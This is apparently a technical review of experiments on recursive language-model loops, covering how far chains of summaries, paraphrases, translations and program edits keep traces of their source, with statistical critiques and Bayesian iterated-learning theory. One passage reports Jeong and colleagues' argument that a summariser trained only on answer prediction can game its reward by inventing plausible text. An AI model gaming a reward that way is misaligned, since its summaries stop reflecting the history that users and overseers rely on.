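The stochastic floor is how often two replicates of one source end in different places, or one minus the agreement within sources. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured it on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model continued a short opening text for 30 steps at a temperature of 0.8. Each new passage was added to a transcript, and the model received the last 12,000 characters at the next step. Kaplanski embedded the last 4,000 characters at each step and sorted the embeddings into twelve clusters with k-means. Two undisturbed runs from the same opening ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time.

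Without this control, an experimenter could easily mistake chance for an effect. If they changed the openings, ran each version once and found that 40% of the pairs ended in different clusters, that would be only about five points above the floor.

Kaplanski gives a 95% interval of 31% to 39% for the floor, which looks too narrow because it was calculated from 600 ordered pairs, counting each pair of runs twice. Four runs from each of 50 openings make only 300 distinct pairs, which would give an interval of roughly 30% to 40%. Even that interval is too narrow, because each run belongs to three pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

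The floor alone does not show how much the opening matters. If the twelve clusters were equally common, two unrelated runs would disagree about 92% of the time, so a floor of 35% would mean that the opening had a strong influence. But if one cluster contained 80% of all runs and the other eleven shared the rest equally, unrelated runs would disagree only 36% of the time, and a floor of 35% is what we would expect if the opening had almost no influence.

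The 35% figure does not transfer directly to repeated summarisation, which replaces the text at every step. In Kaplanski's growing transcript, an early random turn in the story stays visible for many steps and can make two replicates diverge. The opening also stays visible for much of the run, which should keep them similar. In a chain of summaries, the random turn or the opening survives only if each new summary keeps it. Continuing a text also leaves the model much more room to invent than summarising does, so the floor for summaries may well be lower, but finding out requires running replicates of the chain in question.

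Kaplanski also ran loops that replace the text, and reports 0% switching for their undisturbed controls. The corresponding table for the transcript loop also gives 0%, although separate replicates of that loop disagreed 35% of the time. The zeros probably come from comparing each control run with itself, so they do not establish a baseline switching rate for either kind of loop.

In the replacement loop closest to repeated summarisation, Kaplanski told the model to summarise the text and then negate it. Kaplanski ran 1,350 such chains for 40 steps, starting from 15 families of openings, such as philosophical, practical and emotional ones. A classifier given the embedding at step 10 predicted the chain's late cluster with 91% accuracy, but this fell to 63% when its training data contained no chains from the same family. Kaplanski takes the drop to mean that much of the apparent predictability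 was a "family or style fingerprint". Such a fingerprint is evidence that some trace of the opening lasted into the final steps. The evidence is indirect because the classifier used the text at step 10 rather than the opening, and negating the message at every step is very different from plain summarising.

The number of clusters is also uncertain. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups of points without being told how many to find, found only two in the transcript loop, where Kaplanski had set k-means to find twelve. Kaplanski acknowledges that a switch between two of the twelve clusters may be a move within one large basin. Some of the 35% disagreement could therefore be between endpoints that a reader would consider the same.

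A coarser rule does not always lower such a figure. When Kaplanski inserted 400 tokens of foreign text, the share of chains that moved to a new cluster and were still there at the end was 16% with twelve clusters, 10% with four and about 40% with HDBSCAN. Agreement within and between sources must therefore be calculated under the same rule, and the comparison is worth repeating under two or three others.

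### Editing one feature at a time

Agreement rates, like mutual information, don't show which features of the source affect the endpoint. To find out, the experimenter writes a second version of a source that differs in one feature, runs several replicates from each version, and checks whether endpoints differ more often between the two versions than among replicates of a single version.

In the following invented example, four sources are about a late ferry. They differ in genre (news report or short story) and in their central claim about the cause (a worn fuel pump or a sailor's mistake). Each source has ten replicates, and all 40 chains end in one of two sentences.

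| Source | "A ferry arrived late." | "A crew learns to work together." |
|---|---|---|
| News report, fuel pump | 9 | 1 |
| News report, sailor's mistake | 8 | 2 |
| Short story, fuel pump | 1 | 9 |
| Short story, sailor's mistake | 2 | 8 |

On average, 28% of pairs of replicates from the same source reach different endpoints, which is the stochastic floor. The rate is 26% when the two sources share a genre but make different claims, and 75% when they make the same claim in different genres. The endpoint therefore depends largely on the genre, and the claim has no detectable effect. An experimenter who had used only the news report about the pump and the story about the mistake would also have found two endpoints, and might have attributed the difference to the cause of the delay rather than the genre.

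With ten replicates of each version, finding no effect is weak evidence that the claim does not matter. The news reports ended in the first sentence nine times with one cause and eight times with the other, and the 95% margin on that difference is about 30 percentage points either way. A hundred replicates of each version would reduce the margin to about 10 points, but the result would still apply only to this ferry report. A general claim about genre requires making the same edit to many different sources.

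Testing every combination, as in the table, also reveals features that affect the endpoint only when they occur together. For example, the claim might determine the endpoint for short stories but not for news reports, so someone who edited only news reports would miss the claim's effect.

Few edits change just one thing. Turning a news report into a story may also introduce dialogue and a first-person narrator, and either of these could move the endpoint. The experimenter can test them separately, for example by adding dialogue to the news report. It also helps to include a control version that rewords the source but keeps its topic, claim, genre, length and language. If that version moves the endpoint as often as the genre edit does, the summariser is responding to wording.

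Topic is the hardest property of the source text to change on its own, because nearly every noun changes with it. Language is easier, since a translation can keep everything else roughly constant. But the rule for matching endpoints must then ignore language, or every translation will appear to move the chain to a new basin.

Chains from longer sources may take longer to settle. Geng and colleagues compared the length of each starting sentence with the number of distinct sentences its chain produced in 50 steps of rephrasing. The correlation was positive in 22 of 24 combinations of model, decoding method and text collection, and reached 0.64. If an experimenter stops the chains from a short and a long version of a source at the same step, the long version may seem to have a different endpoint only because its chain is still changing.

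Perez and colleagues used regression to study a related question. They ran five 50-step chains from each of 20 human-written texts, and later repeated the experiments with 100 texts. For each of four properties (toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length), they fitted a line that predicts the final text's value from the initial text's value. A slope near 1 means that differences between the sources persist, and a slope near 0 means that chains end at about the same value wherever they start.

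This approach needs no edited sources, but it cannot isolate a cause. If the longest texts in a collection are also the most difficult, the slope for length may partly reflect difficulty. Each line also relates a property of the source only to the same property of the endpoint, so it would miss a case like the one in the table, where the genre of the source determines the subject of the endpoint.

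Reading the endpoints can suggest which features to edit first. Kaplanski had a language model describe the clusters without knowing which loop they came from. In the transcript loop, the clusters differed mainly in register, with sentimental narrative in one and technical tutorials in another. In a loop that paraphrased and replaced its text, they followed the family and topic of the opening. In the summarise-and-negate loop, the texts shared a template, a summary followed by its opposite, but kept content specific to their openings. These descriptions can guide an experiment but can't replace one, because the openings differed in many ways at once.

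### Lasting basins and slow transients

A chain can stay at one endpoint for a long time and still leave it. Suppose 40% of sources quickly reach a sentence about ferries. At each step, the summariser has a 2% chance of replacing this sentence with a more general one, which it then never changes. The share of all chains at the ferry sentence is 33% after 10 steps, 15% after 50 and 0.3% after 250. A researcher who stopped at step 10 would report that the ferry sentence has a basin containing a third of the sources.

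The simplest precaution is to estimate basin mass at several horizons. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues, 2017) does this for physical systems using finite-time basin stability, the probability that a disturbed system returns to the attractor within a given time. The time at which this probability levels off indicates how long a run has to be. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues, 2016) proposes a variant that also takes account of the system's behaviour on the way back, and uses return time as the criterion in a model of the Earth's carbon cycle. For summaries, one could similarly count only the sources whose chains reach an endpoint within, say, 20 steps and list the rest as unsettled, which is better than assigning every unfinished chain to the nearest basin.

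With sampled output, basin masses can stay level while chains forget their source. Suppose two classes each hold half of the chains, and each chain has a 5% chance of switching class at every step. Both basin masses stay at about 50% because the switches in each direction balance. If the source completely determines the starting class, chains from the same source initially agree 50 percentage points more often than chains from different sources. This gap falls to 6 points after ten steps and is practically zero after 50, so plotting it against the number of steps reveals the forgetting.

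A small average revision size can be similarly misleading. Wu and colleagues found that this average fell roughly exponentially before levelling off. But a few chains can make large jumps while the average stays small, and those jumps determine whether a basin lasts.

A more direct test is to restart the summariser from the endpoint. Suppose an experimenter starts 100 new chains from the ferry sentence and runs each for 50 steps, and none leaves the endpoint. The 95% upper limit on the rate of leaving is then about 3 in 5,000 steps, or 0.06% per step. If the rate is constant, chains stay there for at least about 1,700 steps on average. This supports calling the endpoint stable over 50 or 100 steps, but it can't show that the endpoint is permanent. Under full sampling, the source eventually stops influencing any chain, and some image chains changed motif only after hundreds of steps.

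Restarting from a single endpoint can also miss slow change elsewhere. The preliminary results in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) include one chain of 50 stories that changed in bursts separated by periods of little change. The word "magic" lasted through almost the whole chain, while "learn" disappeared after the first few stories. An experimenter who sampled this chain between bursts could have wrongly concluded that it had settled.

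Kaplanski's longer runs show how much a conclusion about basins can depend on when the chains are measured. Kaplanski inserted foreign text of three lengths at step 15 and counted the chains that stayed in the cluster the text had moved them to. After the original 30 steps, the figures were 51% for 1,500 tokens, 31% for 2,000 and 40% for 3,000, so the middle length appeared less effective. After another 50 steps, with the cluster definitions unchanged, they were 53%, 46% and 46%. The dip at 2,000 tokens had shrunk from 14 points to 4, and its 95% interval now included zero.

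Redefining the clusters made an even larger difference. When Kaplanski refitted them to the original and extended runs together, the figures at step 30 fell from 51%, 31% and 40% to 19%, 15% and 22%, although the texts at that step were the same. A change in the classes can therefore look like chains leaving their basins, so an experimenter who extends a run should keep the original endpoint classes for the main comparison and report any refitted ones separately.

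## What experiments with chains of language models have found

Most experiments with chains of language models compare each text with the one or two before it. Perez and colleagues compared the last text of each chain with the first, so their study comes closer than most to testing whether the endpoint depends on the source.

### Predicting the end of a chain from its beginning

The 20 sources were five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments, chosen to cover a wide range of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3, processed each text for 50 steps under each of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write an original text inspired by it, or continue it. With five runs per source, each pairing of model and instruction had 100 chains.

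The line they fitted for each property has the form

final value = I + s × initial value,

where s is the slope and I is the intercept (in this formula only, not mutual information). To turn the line into an attractor, they suppose that another 50 steps would follow the same line, and so would the 50 after that. One value stays the same under this rule. It solves l = I + s × l, which gives

l = I / (1 − s).

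After k blocks of 50 steps, the predicted value is l + sᵏ × (initial value − l). If s is between −1 and 1, the distance from l shrinks with every block. Perez and colleagues call l the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. With I = 0.3 and s = 0.5, l is 0.6, and a text that starts at −0.4 moves to 0.1, then 0.35, then 0.475.

The fitted lines implied an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. A second statistical model separated the effects of these three factors on the strength of the attractors.

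| Comparison | Difference in strength (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|
| "Continue" over "take inspiration" | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| "Take inspiration" over "rephrase" | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| "Continue" over "rephrase" | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Toxicity over positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity over difficulty | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity over length | 0.24 to 0.47 |

Fifteen of the 20 sources were abstracts and news articles, which presumably contain little toxicity, so the slope for toxicity must depend heavily on a few rude comments. A repeat with 100 sources, run only on the smaller Llama 3 model, gave similar strengths and positions.

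Even when toxicity has a strong attractor, the final text can still be recognisably derived from its source. One of the comments was an angry message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 steps of "continue", GPT-3.5 produced a tribute to a dead friend, and after 50 steps of "take inspiration", it produced a reflection on authentic relationships. The "rephrase" chain ended with a calmer message that still broke off the friendship over an accusation of dishonesty and disrespectful remarks about Vietnam. Most of the abuse had gone, but anyone could match this message to its source.

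### What the slope can miss

The regression assumes that one line describes where every chain is heading. Suppose the sources' positivity scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and every positive source ends at 0.5 and every negative one at −0.5. The covariance between first and last values is half the average absolute source value, or 0.25, and the variance of the source values is 1/3. The slope is therefore 0.75 and the intercept is zero, which puts the attractor at 0 with a strength of 0.25, although every chain ends 0.5 away from it. The line still explains 75% of the variance in the final values, so a good fit does not rule out this error.

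The opposite error occurs if sources that score above 0.5 or below −0.5 end at 1 and all others end at 0.

| Rule for the endpoint | Slope | Position | Strength | Information about the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for positive sources, −0.5 for negative ones | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 1 for extreme sources, 0 for moderate ones | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 bit |

Under the second rule, the attractor has the maximum possible strength but lies at a value where no chain ends, and the endpoint still contains one full bit of information about its source.

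Perez and colleagues found that positivity scores for both Llama 3 models clustered around two separate peaks, so a single position cannot describe them. Comparing the five runs from each text could show whether the source or chance determines which peak a chain reaches.

Even when a straight line is the right description, the amount of surviving information depends on how widely the runs scatter around it. For normally distributed values it is

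½ log₂(1 + s²V/N) bits,

where V is the variance of the source values and N the variance of the scatter. Take V = 1. A slope of 0.1 with a scatter of standard deviation 0.01 preserves 3.3 bits, while a slope of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1 preserves only 0.16. The attractor in the first case has a strength of 0.9, against 0.5 in the second, yet the endpoints carry about twenty times as much information about their sources.

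If the slope clearly differs from zero, the endpoint depends on the source. But even if the slope is zero, the endpoint may depend on the source through a curved relationship, or through a property that nobody scored, such as the topic.

Perez and colleagues checked their method by fitting lines to the first ten steps and comparing the predicted attractors, by eye, with the texts after 50 steps. The scores had moved in the predicted directions. A stricter check would run the chains for another 50 steps and fit a new line relating the scores at step 50 to those at step 100. In both invented examples that line would have a slope of 1, because no chain moves any further, and the supposed attractor would disappear. Ten steps can also be too few to show how a chain will behave. One Mistral chain under "continue" went from 12 hashtags in one text to 283 in the next, at step 14. Perez and colleagues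 left hashtags out of the main analysis for that model and instruction.

They also tested whether the scores after later steps had a different distribution from those after the first. In most cases they did, and increasingly so as the chains went on. This is good evidence that a single step is a poor guide to a long chain. For example, Mistral's texts were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama 3 model after one step of "take inspiration", but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. The changing distributions don't show that texts from different sources have become the same, however. If every text grew by ten words at each step, the distribution of lengths would keep changing while every difference between the sources remained.

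The generated texts are public, so a matching test with the 20 sources as candidates would need no new chains.

### Cycles and repeats within a chain

The paraphrase experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues are larger, but they mainly measure stability. Wang and colleagues started their main English chains from 1,000 sentences. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable became the next input, so the chain was less random than its temperature of 0.6 suggests. On their measure of two-step cycles, where 1 is perfect repetition, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

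Other tasks gave similar results on paragraphs, from 0.65 for making informal text formal to 0.87 for translating back and forth. When the prompt also included the previous paraphrase and asked for something different from both texts, the two-step cycle became a three-step one. A prompt that required more variety in grammar and syntax reduced the score for GPT-4o-mini from 0.80 to 0.67. Texts two rounds apart still differed by only 0.33 in edit distance (the share of characters to change), compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.

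The score compares each chain only with itself, so it would be the same whether all 1,000 sentences fell into one shared cycle or each fell into its own. However, Wang and colleagues report that the models with the strongest cycles tended to preserve more of the meaning, which suggests that the cycles remained specific to their sentences.

Wang and colleagues found that the cycles persisted when they alternated between four models, and that the texts became easier for Llama 3 8B to predict even when other models had written them. They conclude that different models are drawn to a common statistical optimum. The evidence supports this for each sentence taken separately, but it doesn't show that different sentences converge on the same text, because the models could be drawn to the same phrasing of each sentence and still keep all 1,000 sentences distinct.

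One of their measurements bears more directly on the source, although they did not use it for that purpose. They calculated how well a model could predict each text from the one after it. Prediction was difficult at first and became much easier within a few rounds. A step cannot lose more information about the source than the uncertainty that remains about the old text once the new one is known, so the most a step can lose falls as the old text becomes easier to reconstruct.

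The limit is loose, however. In the paragraph experiment with GPT-4o-mini, perplexity was 1.19, meaning the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 1.19 equally likely options. If the backward figure is similar, as it was in the sentence chains, the limit is 0.25 bits per token, or 25 bits for a paragraph of 100 tokens. Identifying one source among a thousand takes only about 10 bits, so a step could lose all of that information and stay well within the limit.

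Geng and colleagues took the first sentence from each of 450 documents, 150 each from collections of book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. Four models rephrased each sentence for 50 steps, once with greedy decoding and once with sampling. Greedy chains typically reached a fixed point or short cycle after a few steps, whereas sampled chains kept producing new sentences for much longer. With GPT-4o-mini, changing the prompt made much less difference than changing the decoding method. Some sentences still recurred when chains alternated between prompts, or between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

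In repeated round-trip translation, Google Translate, which nearly always gives the same output for the same input, produced far fewer distinct sentences than GPT-4o-mini did with sampling. Sampling produced more variety with longer texts. When GPT-4o-mini rephrased whole paragraphs 50 times, it produced between 20 and 27 distinct sentences for every sentence in the original, depending on the collection of texts.

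All these counts are of distinct texts within a chain. They neither determine nor are determined by the number of distinct endpoints across sources, which is closer to the count of motifs in the image-and-caption loops. A hundred chains can have the same internal variety whether each stops at a different sentence or all stop at the same one. A chain that never settles can preserve its source as well as one that does, if it keeps rewording a report of the same mayor's resignation. Geng and colleagues also list similarity to the original sentence among their measures, which helps to track drift but does not show whether an endpoint is closer to its own source than to the other 449 sources.

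A fixed point can retain much of its source text. In *Cyclic linguistic attractors?*, a 2026 Language Log post, the author used Google Translate to pass two sentences from a news story back and forth between English and French. The story was about Donald Trump firing Pam Bondi as attorney general and naming her temporary replacement. The text stopped changing within a few round trips. "Fired" had become "relieved of her duties", but every name and office remained. This is only one passage, and a reader commented that news prose is unusually formulaic, with standard equivalents in many languages, so a novel might fare worse.

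### Factual loss in translation

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) did compare later texts with the source. They took 150 documents of 100 to 200 words from each of the same three collections and translated them from English into another language and back, 100 times. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with six languages. They measured factual accuracy by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each English text into small claims and check them against the original document. The score is the share of claims that the original supports.

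Accuracy fell faster with Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese than with French, German and Dutch. On the news articles, the average gradient of the score was −0.004 for Llama with French and −0.038 for Mistral with Thai. These gradients are useful for ranking but can't be average losses per round trip, since a hundred losses of 0.038 would add up to 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

More complicated chains lost accuracy quickly. A chain with four intermediate languages and two models in random order scored 0.054 after ten rounds and 0.04 after a hundred. Two simpler designs with French and Thai scored 0.063 and 0.075 after ten rounds and also fell to 0.04 by the end.

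A text can be inaccurate and still depend on its source, so a score of 0.04 does not necessarily mean that the source is almost completely lost. Mohamed and colleagues cite a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After 100 round trips through Thai, in Llama's version, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a large rock. Hardly any of that is true, but a judge with a list of 150 news articles could probably still identify the right one from the sum of money, the car and the rock.

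Vague summaries, by contrast, can score 1 while identifying nothing, because the score covers only the claims that remain.

A simple control would be to score each final text against the other documents as well as its own source. If it scored 0.04 against its source and 0.001 against the others, something specific to the source would have survived. If it scored 0.04 against all of them, the remaining accuracy would come from claims general enough to fit almost any article. Mohamed and colleagues do not report this comparison.

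Combining models had no consistent effect on accuracy. With French, alternating between Llama and Mistral was slightly worse than using either alone, but with Thai it was better than using Mistral alone. Adding a third model, Gemma 2 9B, slowed the loss in translation but caused the steepest loss in a rephrasing experiment on 30 news articles. In Perez and colleagues' mixed chains, the attractor often, but not always, lay between those of the two models. A pipeline that alternates between summarisers therefore needs to be measured directly, because averaging the results for each summariser could be misleading.

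### Programs that hardly change

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied chains of short computer programs that instruct an agent moving around a grid. Researchers increasingly use language models to modify programs in evolutionary searches, which keep the variants that perform best. Gurkan and colleagues removed this selection and accepted every valid modification, so that any pattern would come from the model. They recorded each exact program and its structure, in which placeholders replace the particular actions, directions and conditions.

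The experiment used 50 versions of the instruction, written with the help of ChatGPT, and ran each from three starting programs for 300 steps with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In 87% of these 150 chains, the model visited fewer than 20 structures. A conventional method, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, visited about 143.

The results depended greatly on the instruction. This table gives averages over 30 runs from the same starting program.

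| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| Include exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Make minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| Restructure slightly | 44 | 16 |
| Apply a small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |

Gurkan and colleagues describe the low counts as convergence towards attractors, but a chain can visit few structures either because it moved to one that the model tends to produce or because it barely left the one it started with. The counts seem to include the starting program, since the highest is 301 for a chain of 300 steps. If so, a chain with a count of one never left its original structure, and an average of 1.7 means that most chains visited at most one other.

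In the comparison of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4's chains visited as few as six programs and one structure. Chains that visit so few structures would preserve the structure of their source almost perfectly, so on this reading these chains retained more of their source than any others in the study. Chains that visited 140 structures had far more chances to lose the source's structure.

Larger starting programs led to somewhat higher counts, but Gurkan and colleagues do not report whether chains from different starting programs reached the same endpoints. The 30 runs from a single program could provide a baseline for how much endpoints vary by chance. Testing whether the starting program matters would also require comparing endpoints across the three groups of chains in the first experiment.

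### How tightly an instruction binds the output

The order of the three instructions in Perez and colleagues' results suggests that a model pulls text more strongly towards its own attractors when it has more freedom. But the instructions also differ in other ways. Under "continue", the model writes new text that follows the old text, whereas under "rephrase" it writes a replacement.

A better-controlled test used the smaller Llama 3 model. Every prompt asked for an original text inspired by the input, but the permitted changes ranged from "very minor" through "moderate" to "radical". Greater freedom produced stronger attractors for toxicity, positivity and difficulty, but not for length, probably because permission to make radical changes concerns content more than length.

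Mohamed and colleagues compared three translation prompts on 30 news articles, ranging from a bare request to translate to a list of rules against adding, omitting or changing any detail. The stricter the prompt, the more factually accurate the text remained. Randomness in decoding also weakens the text's connection to the input. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Perez and colleagues found that raising the temperature strengthened the attractors under "rephrase" and "take inspiration" but not under "continue", where the model already had plenty of freedom.

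This is consistent with the program experiment, where the freest instruction produced the most variety and the most restrictive produced the least. That variety was within each chain, whereas the attractors of Perez and colleagues describe how similar different chains become. A loose instruction can increase both, because it lets a chain pass through many texts and also lets chains from an angry comment and a news report drift towards the same warm, uplifting prose. A tight instruction keeps each chain near its own source, where it soon starts to repeat itself, so quick repetition may be a sign that the source has survived.

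The wording of an instruction does not always show how tightly it constrains the output. Gurkan and colleagues found that instructions with similar meanings could lead to very different amounts of exploration. Perez and colleagues, however, got much the same attractors from five rewordings of each of their instructions.

A request for a summary does not fit neatly on this scale, because a summary should add nothing to the original but must leave things out to meet a length limit. Facts can disappear quickly while the topic stays the same. The facts that remain should then last a long time, because summarising an already short text is close to rephrasing, the instruction with the weakest attractors in Perez and colleagues' experiment. This is only a prediction from other tasks. An experimenter could test it by comparing "give the gist in thirty words" with "summarise in thirty words and keep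 every name and number that fits".

### Actual summaries and newer models

A limited search found no published experiment that repeatedly feeds a model's summary back into an ordinary summarisation prompt, with nothing added along the way, and compares the endpoints of different sources, though one may well exist. The closest one found is Kaplanski's summarise-and-negate loop.

Studies of summarisation for agents usually add new material at each step. *ConCise* (2026) considers systems that answer questions over several rounds of document retrieval, with a summariser that merges its previous summary with the latest evidence. A fact retrieved early and never again can reach the final summary only through every summary in between. The paper concludes from this that the fidelity of early facts steadily declines, and proposes adding each round's conclusion to a list that the system never compresses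 again. But under the data-processing inequality, the premise implies only that information about the fact cannot increase, and it could stay the same.

Jeong and colleagues describe a different danger, which comes from training. If training rewards a summary only for helping another model predict an answer, the summariser can earn the reward by inventing plausible text that points to that answer, since many different histories can lead to it. The summary then need not depend on the history beyond what the answer requires. They add a second training objective, called recursive consistency, to discourage this. Their argument shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it occurs in a chain without new input.

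Most of the models in these experiments are also old. Perez and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Mohamed and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier. Gurkan and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, but ran only one chain for each pairing of model and prompt in that comparison. The search found one chain experiment on a large model from 2026, the revision study by Wu and colleagues. Its results again describe how quickly the abstracts stopped changing, not how much they came to resemble one another.

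The older results give no simple rule for predicting how a more capable model would behave. Llama 3 70B had weaker attractors than the 8B version, by 0.03 to 0.31 on Perez and colleagues' scale, and weaker paraphrase cycles, at 0.60 against 0.72. In the program experiment, turning on reasoning made both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite explore more. But Mixtral 8x7B's attractors were not clearly weaker than those of the much smaller Mistral 7B, and if anything were slightly stronger.

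## Why a chain can converge on the summariser's prior

Many of the chains in these experiments drifted towards content that the model produces readily, such as polite prose or dramatic scenery. Research on the evolution of languages offers an explanation. If each link in a chain combines its input with prior expectations in a particular way, the endpoints eventually reflect only those expectations, not the source.

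### Learners who learn from one another

People learn a language from others who once learned it themselves. Simon Kirby's model of this process, called iterated learning, is a chain in which each learner sees some sentences, forms a hypothesis about the language behind them and produces new sentences for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain leads if every learner follows Bayes' rule:

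P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d).

Here h is a hypothesis and d is the data the learner sees. The prior, P(h), is the probability the learner gives h before seeing any data. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability of the data if h is true, and P(d) is the average likelihood over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The result is the posterior, P(h | d), the probability the learner gives h after seeing d. Each learner samples one hypothesis from the posterior, samples new data from the likelihood for that hypothesis, and passes on only the new data.

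The prior is a stable distribution for this chain. To see why, suppose that one learner's hypothesis follows the prior. The data that this learner produces then have probabilities P(d), by the definition of P(d). The probability that the next learner adopts hypothesis h is

Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible data. The first step substitutes Bayes' rule, so that P(d) cancels. The second uses the fact that the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to one. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. If learners can also get from any hypothesis to any other and do not move through them in a fixed cycle, the chain approaches the prior from every starting point.

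Griffiths and Kalish prove a matching result for the data, which are closer to a chain of texts than the hypotheses are. In the long run, the data are distributed as if someone had drawn a hypothesis from the prior and then produced data from it. The prior affects every step of the chain, while the source enters only once. Griffiths and Kalish also point out that the procedure is a form of Gibbs sampling, with the hypothesis and the data as the two variables.

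### Two hypotheses and a garbled message

Suppose villagers pass on word of whether the ferry leaves from the north or south pier. Before hearing anything, everyone gives the north pier a probability of 0.7. Each person then hears one shouted message, and because of the wind they hear the pier the speaker meant only 90% of the time.

A listener who hears "north" raises the probability of the north pier to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03) = 0.95, and one who hears "south" lowers it to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27) = 0.21. If the speaker believes in the north pier, the listener believes in it too with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.88. If the speaker believes in the south pier, the listener believes in the north pier with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.28.

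In the long run, people must switch from north to south as often as from south to north. If x is the share who believe in the north pier, then 0.12x = 0.28(1 − x), so x = 0.7, which is the prior. The last column of this table is for a first speaker who was equally likely to believe in either pier.

| Passes | Chance of "north" if the first speaker believed north | Chance of "north" if the first speaker believed south | Information about the first speaker (bits) |
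|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.00003 |

Each pass multiplies the gap between the two middle columns by about 0.6. As in the earlier proof for full sampling, we can treat each pass as having two possible outcomes. With probability 0.4 the listener ignores the speaker and draws a pier from the prior, and otherwise copies the speaker's belief.

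More reliable messages slow the chain's convergence but don't change where it ends, as long as some errors remain. The two columns come within one percentage point of each other after nine passes at 90% reliability, and after nearly a hundred at 99%. If the messages are perfect, each belief is a fixed point, so everyone in the chain keeps the first speaker's belief.

With many hypotheses, finding the exact rate of convergence requires the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, but the same reasoning gives a simple bound. If, under every hypothesis, the probability of each possible d is at least c times its average P(d), then each step draws afresh from the prior with probability at least c. In the village example, c is 0.1 / 0.66 = 0.15, which guarantees a gap below one percentage point after 29 passes, about three times as many as needed. For long texts, c would be far too small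 for this bound to help, as with the earlier one.

### Rising lines

Psychologists tested the prediction on 288 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, using a task where people's biases were already known. In earlier experiments, people had learned a relation between two quantities with the least training when it was a rising straight line.

In each of 50 training trials, a participant saw a horizontal bar, used a slider to set the height of a vertical bar, and then saw the correct height. Another 50 trials gave no feedback, and the participant's answers in those trials became the "correct" heights for training the next participant, who did not know where they came from. Each chain had nine participants, and eight chains started from each of four relations: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve and random pairs of values.

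Of the 32 chains, 28 converged on a rising line, most of them within a few generations. Three converged on a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth generation.

The three exceptions are compatible with a prior that gives most of its weight to rising lines and a little to falling ones. They could also be chains still influenced by their source, because two of the three had started from a falling line. There are too few chains to tell these explanations apart. Even if the start had no influence, there would be about a 15% chance that two or more of the three exceptions came from the eight chains that started from a falling line. The pull towards rising lines is clear, but nine generations and eight chains per condition are too few to establish that the source had lost all its influence.

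### What does GPT-4 expect?

If a chain of learners converges on the prior, one can run a chain to find the prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In one task, the model read a man's current age and predicted the age he would reach. A program then drew a new current age at random between 1 and the prediction, and the model predicted again. For each task, Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps at a temperature of 1 and treated the final predictions as samples from the model's prior.

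The results looked much like those of similar experiments with people. For six everyday quantities, including lifespans, film takings and baking times for cakes, GPT-4's most common answers matched people's. The clearest difference was that GPT-4 predicted the reigns of pharaohs more realistically than people, who overestimate them because they assume modern lifespans. Zhu and Griffiths made these comparisons by eye, because the human data were available only as published graphs.

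Zhu and Griffiths ran a stricter check using questions about how strongly a protein affects a gene. They collected new judgements from GPT-4 and tried to predict them with the prior that the chains had produced. For proteins that switch a gene on, the correlation was 0.86, against 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, it was 0.79 against 0.72, although the average error of the chains' prior was slightly larger. The chains' prior therefore has some predictive value, but not much more than the uniform prior.

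They also asked about events for which no human prior is known, such as the arrival of superhuman AI. The median answer was 2042, which nobody can check yet.

In the coin task, GPT-4 received the number of heads in ten tosses and predicted the number in another hundred. The program then simulated ten tosses of a coin with that chance of heads. The chains clustered near 0% and 100% heads, as they do with people. Taken literally, this means GPT-4's prior favours coins that nearly always land on the same side.

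Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose the model only scales up the count it is given, so seven heads in ten becomes 70 in 100. The next ten tosses will then contain seven heads on average, but perhaps six or eight, and the chain continues from that new count. Once all ten tosses come up heads, the model predicts 100 heads, and no tail can appear again. Every chain ends at all heads or all tails, even though the model has no prior about coins.

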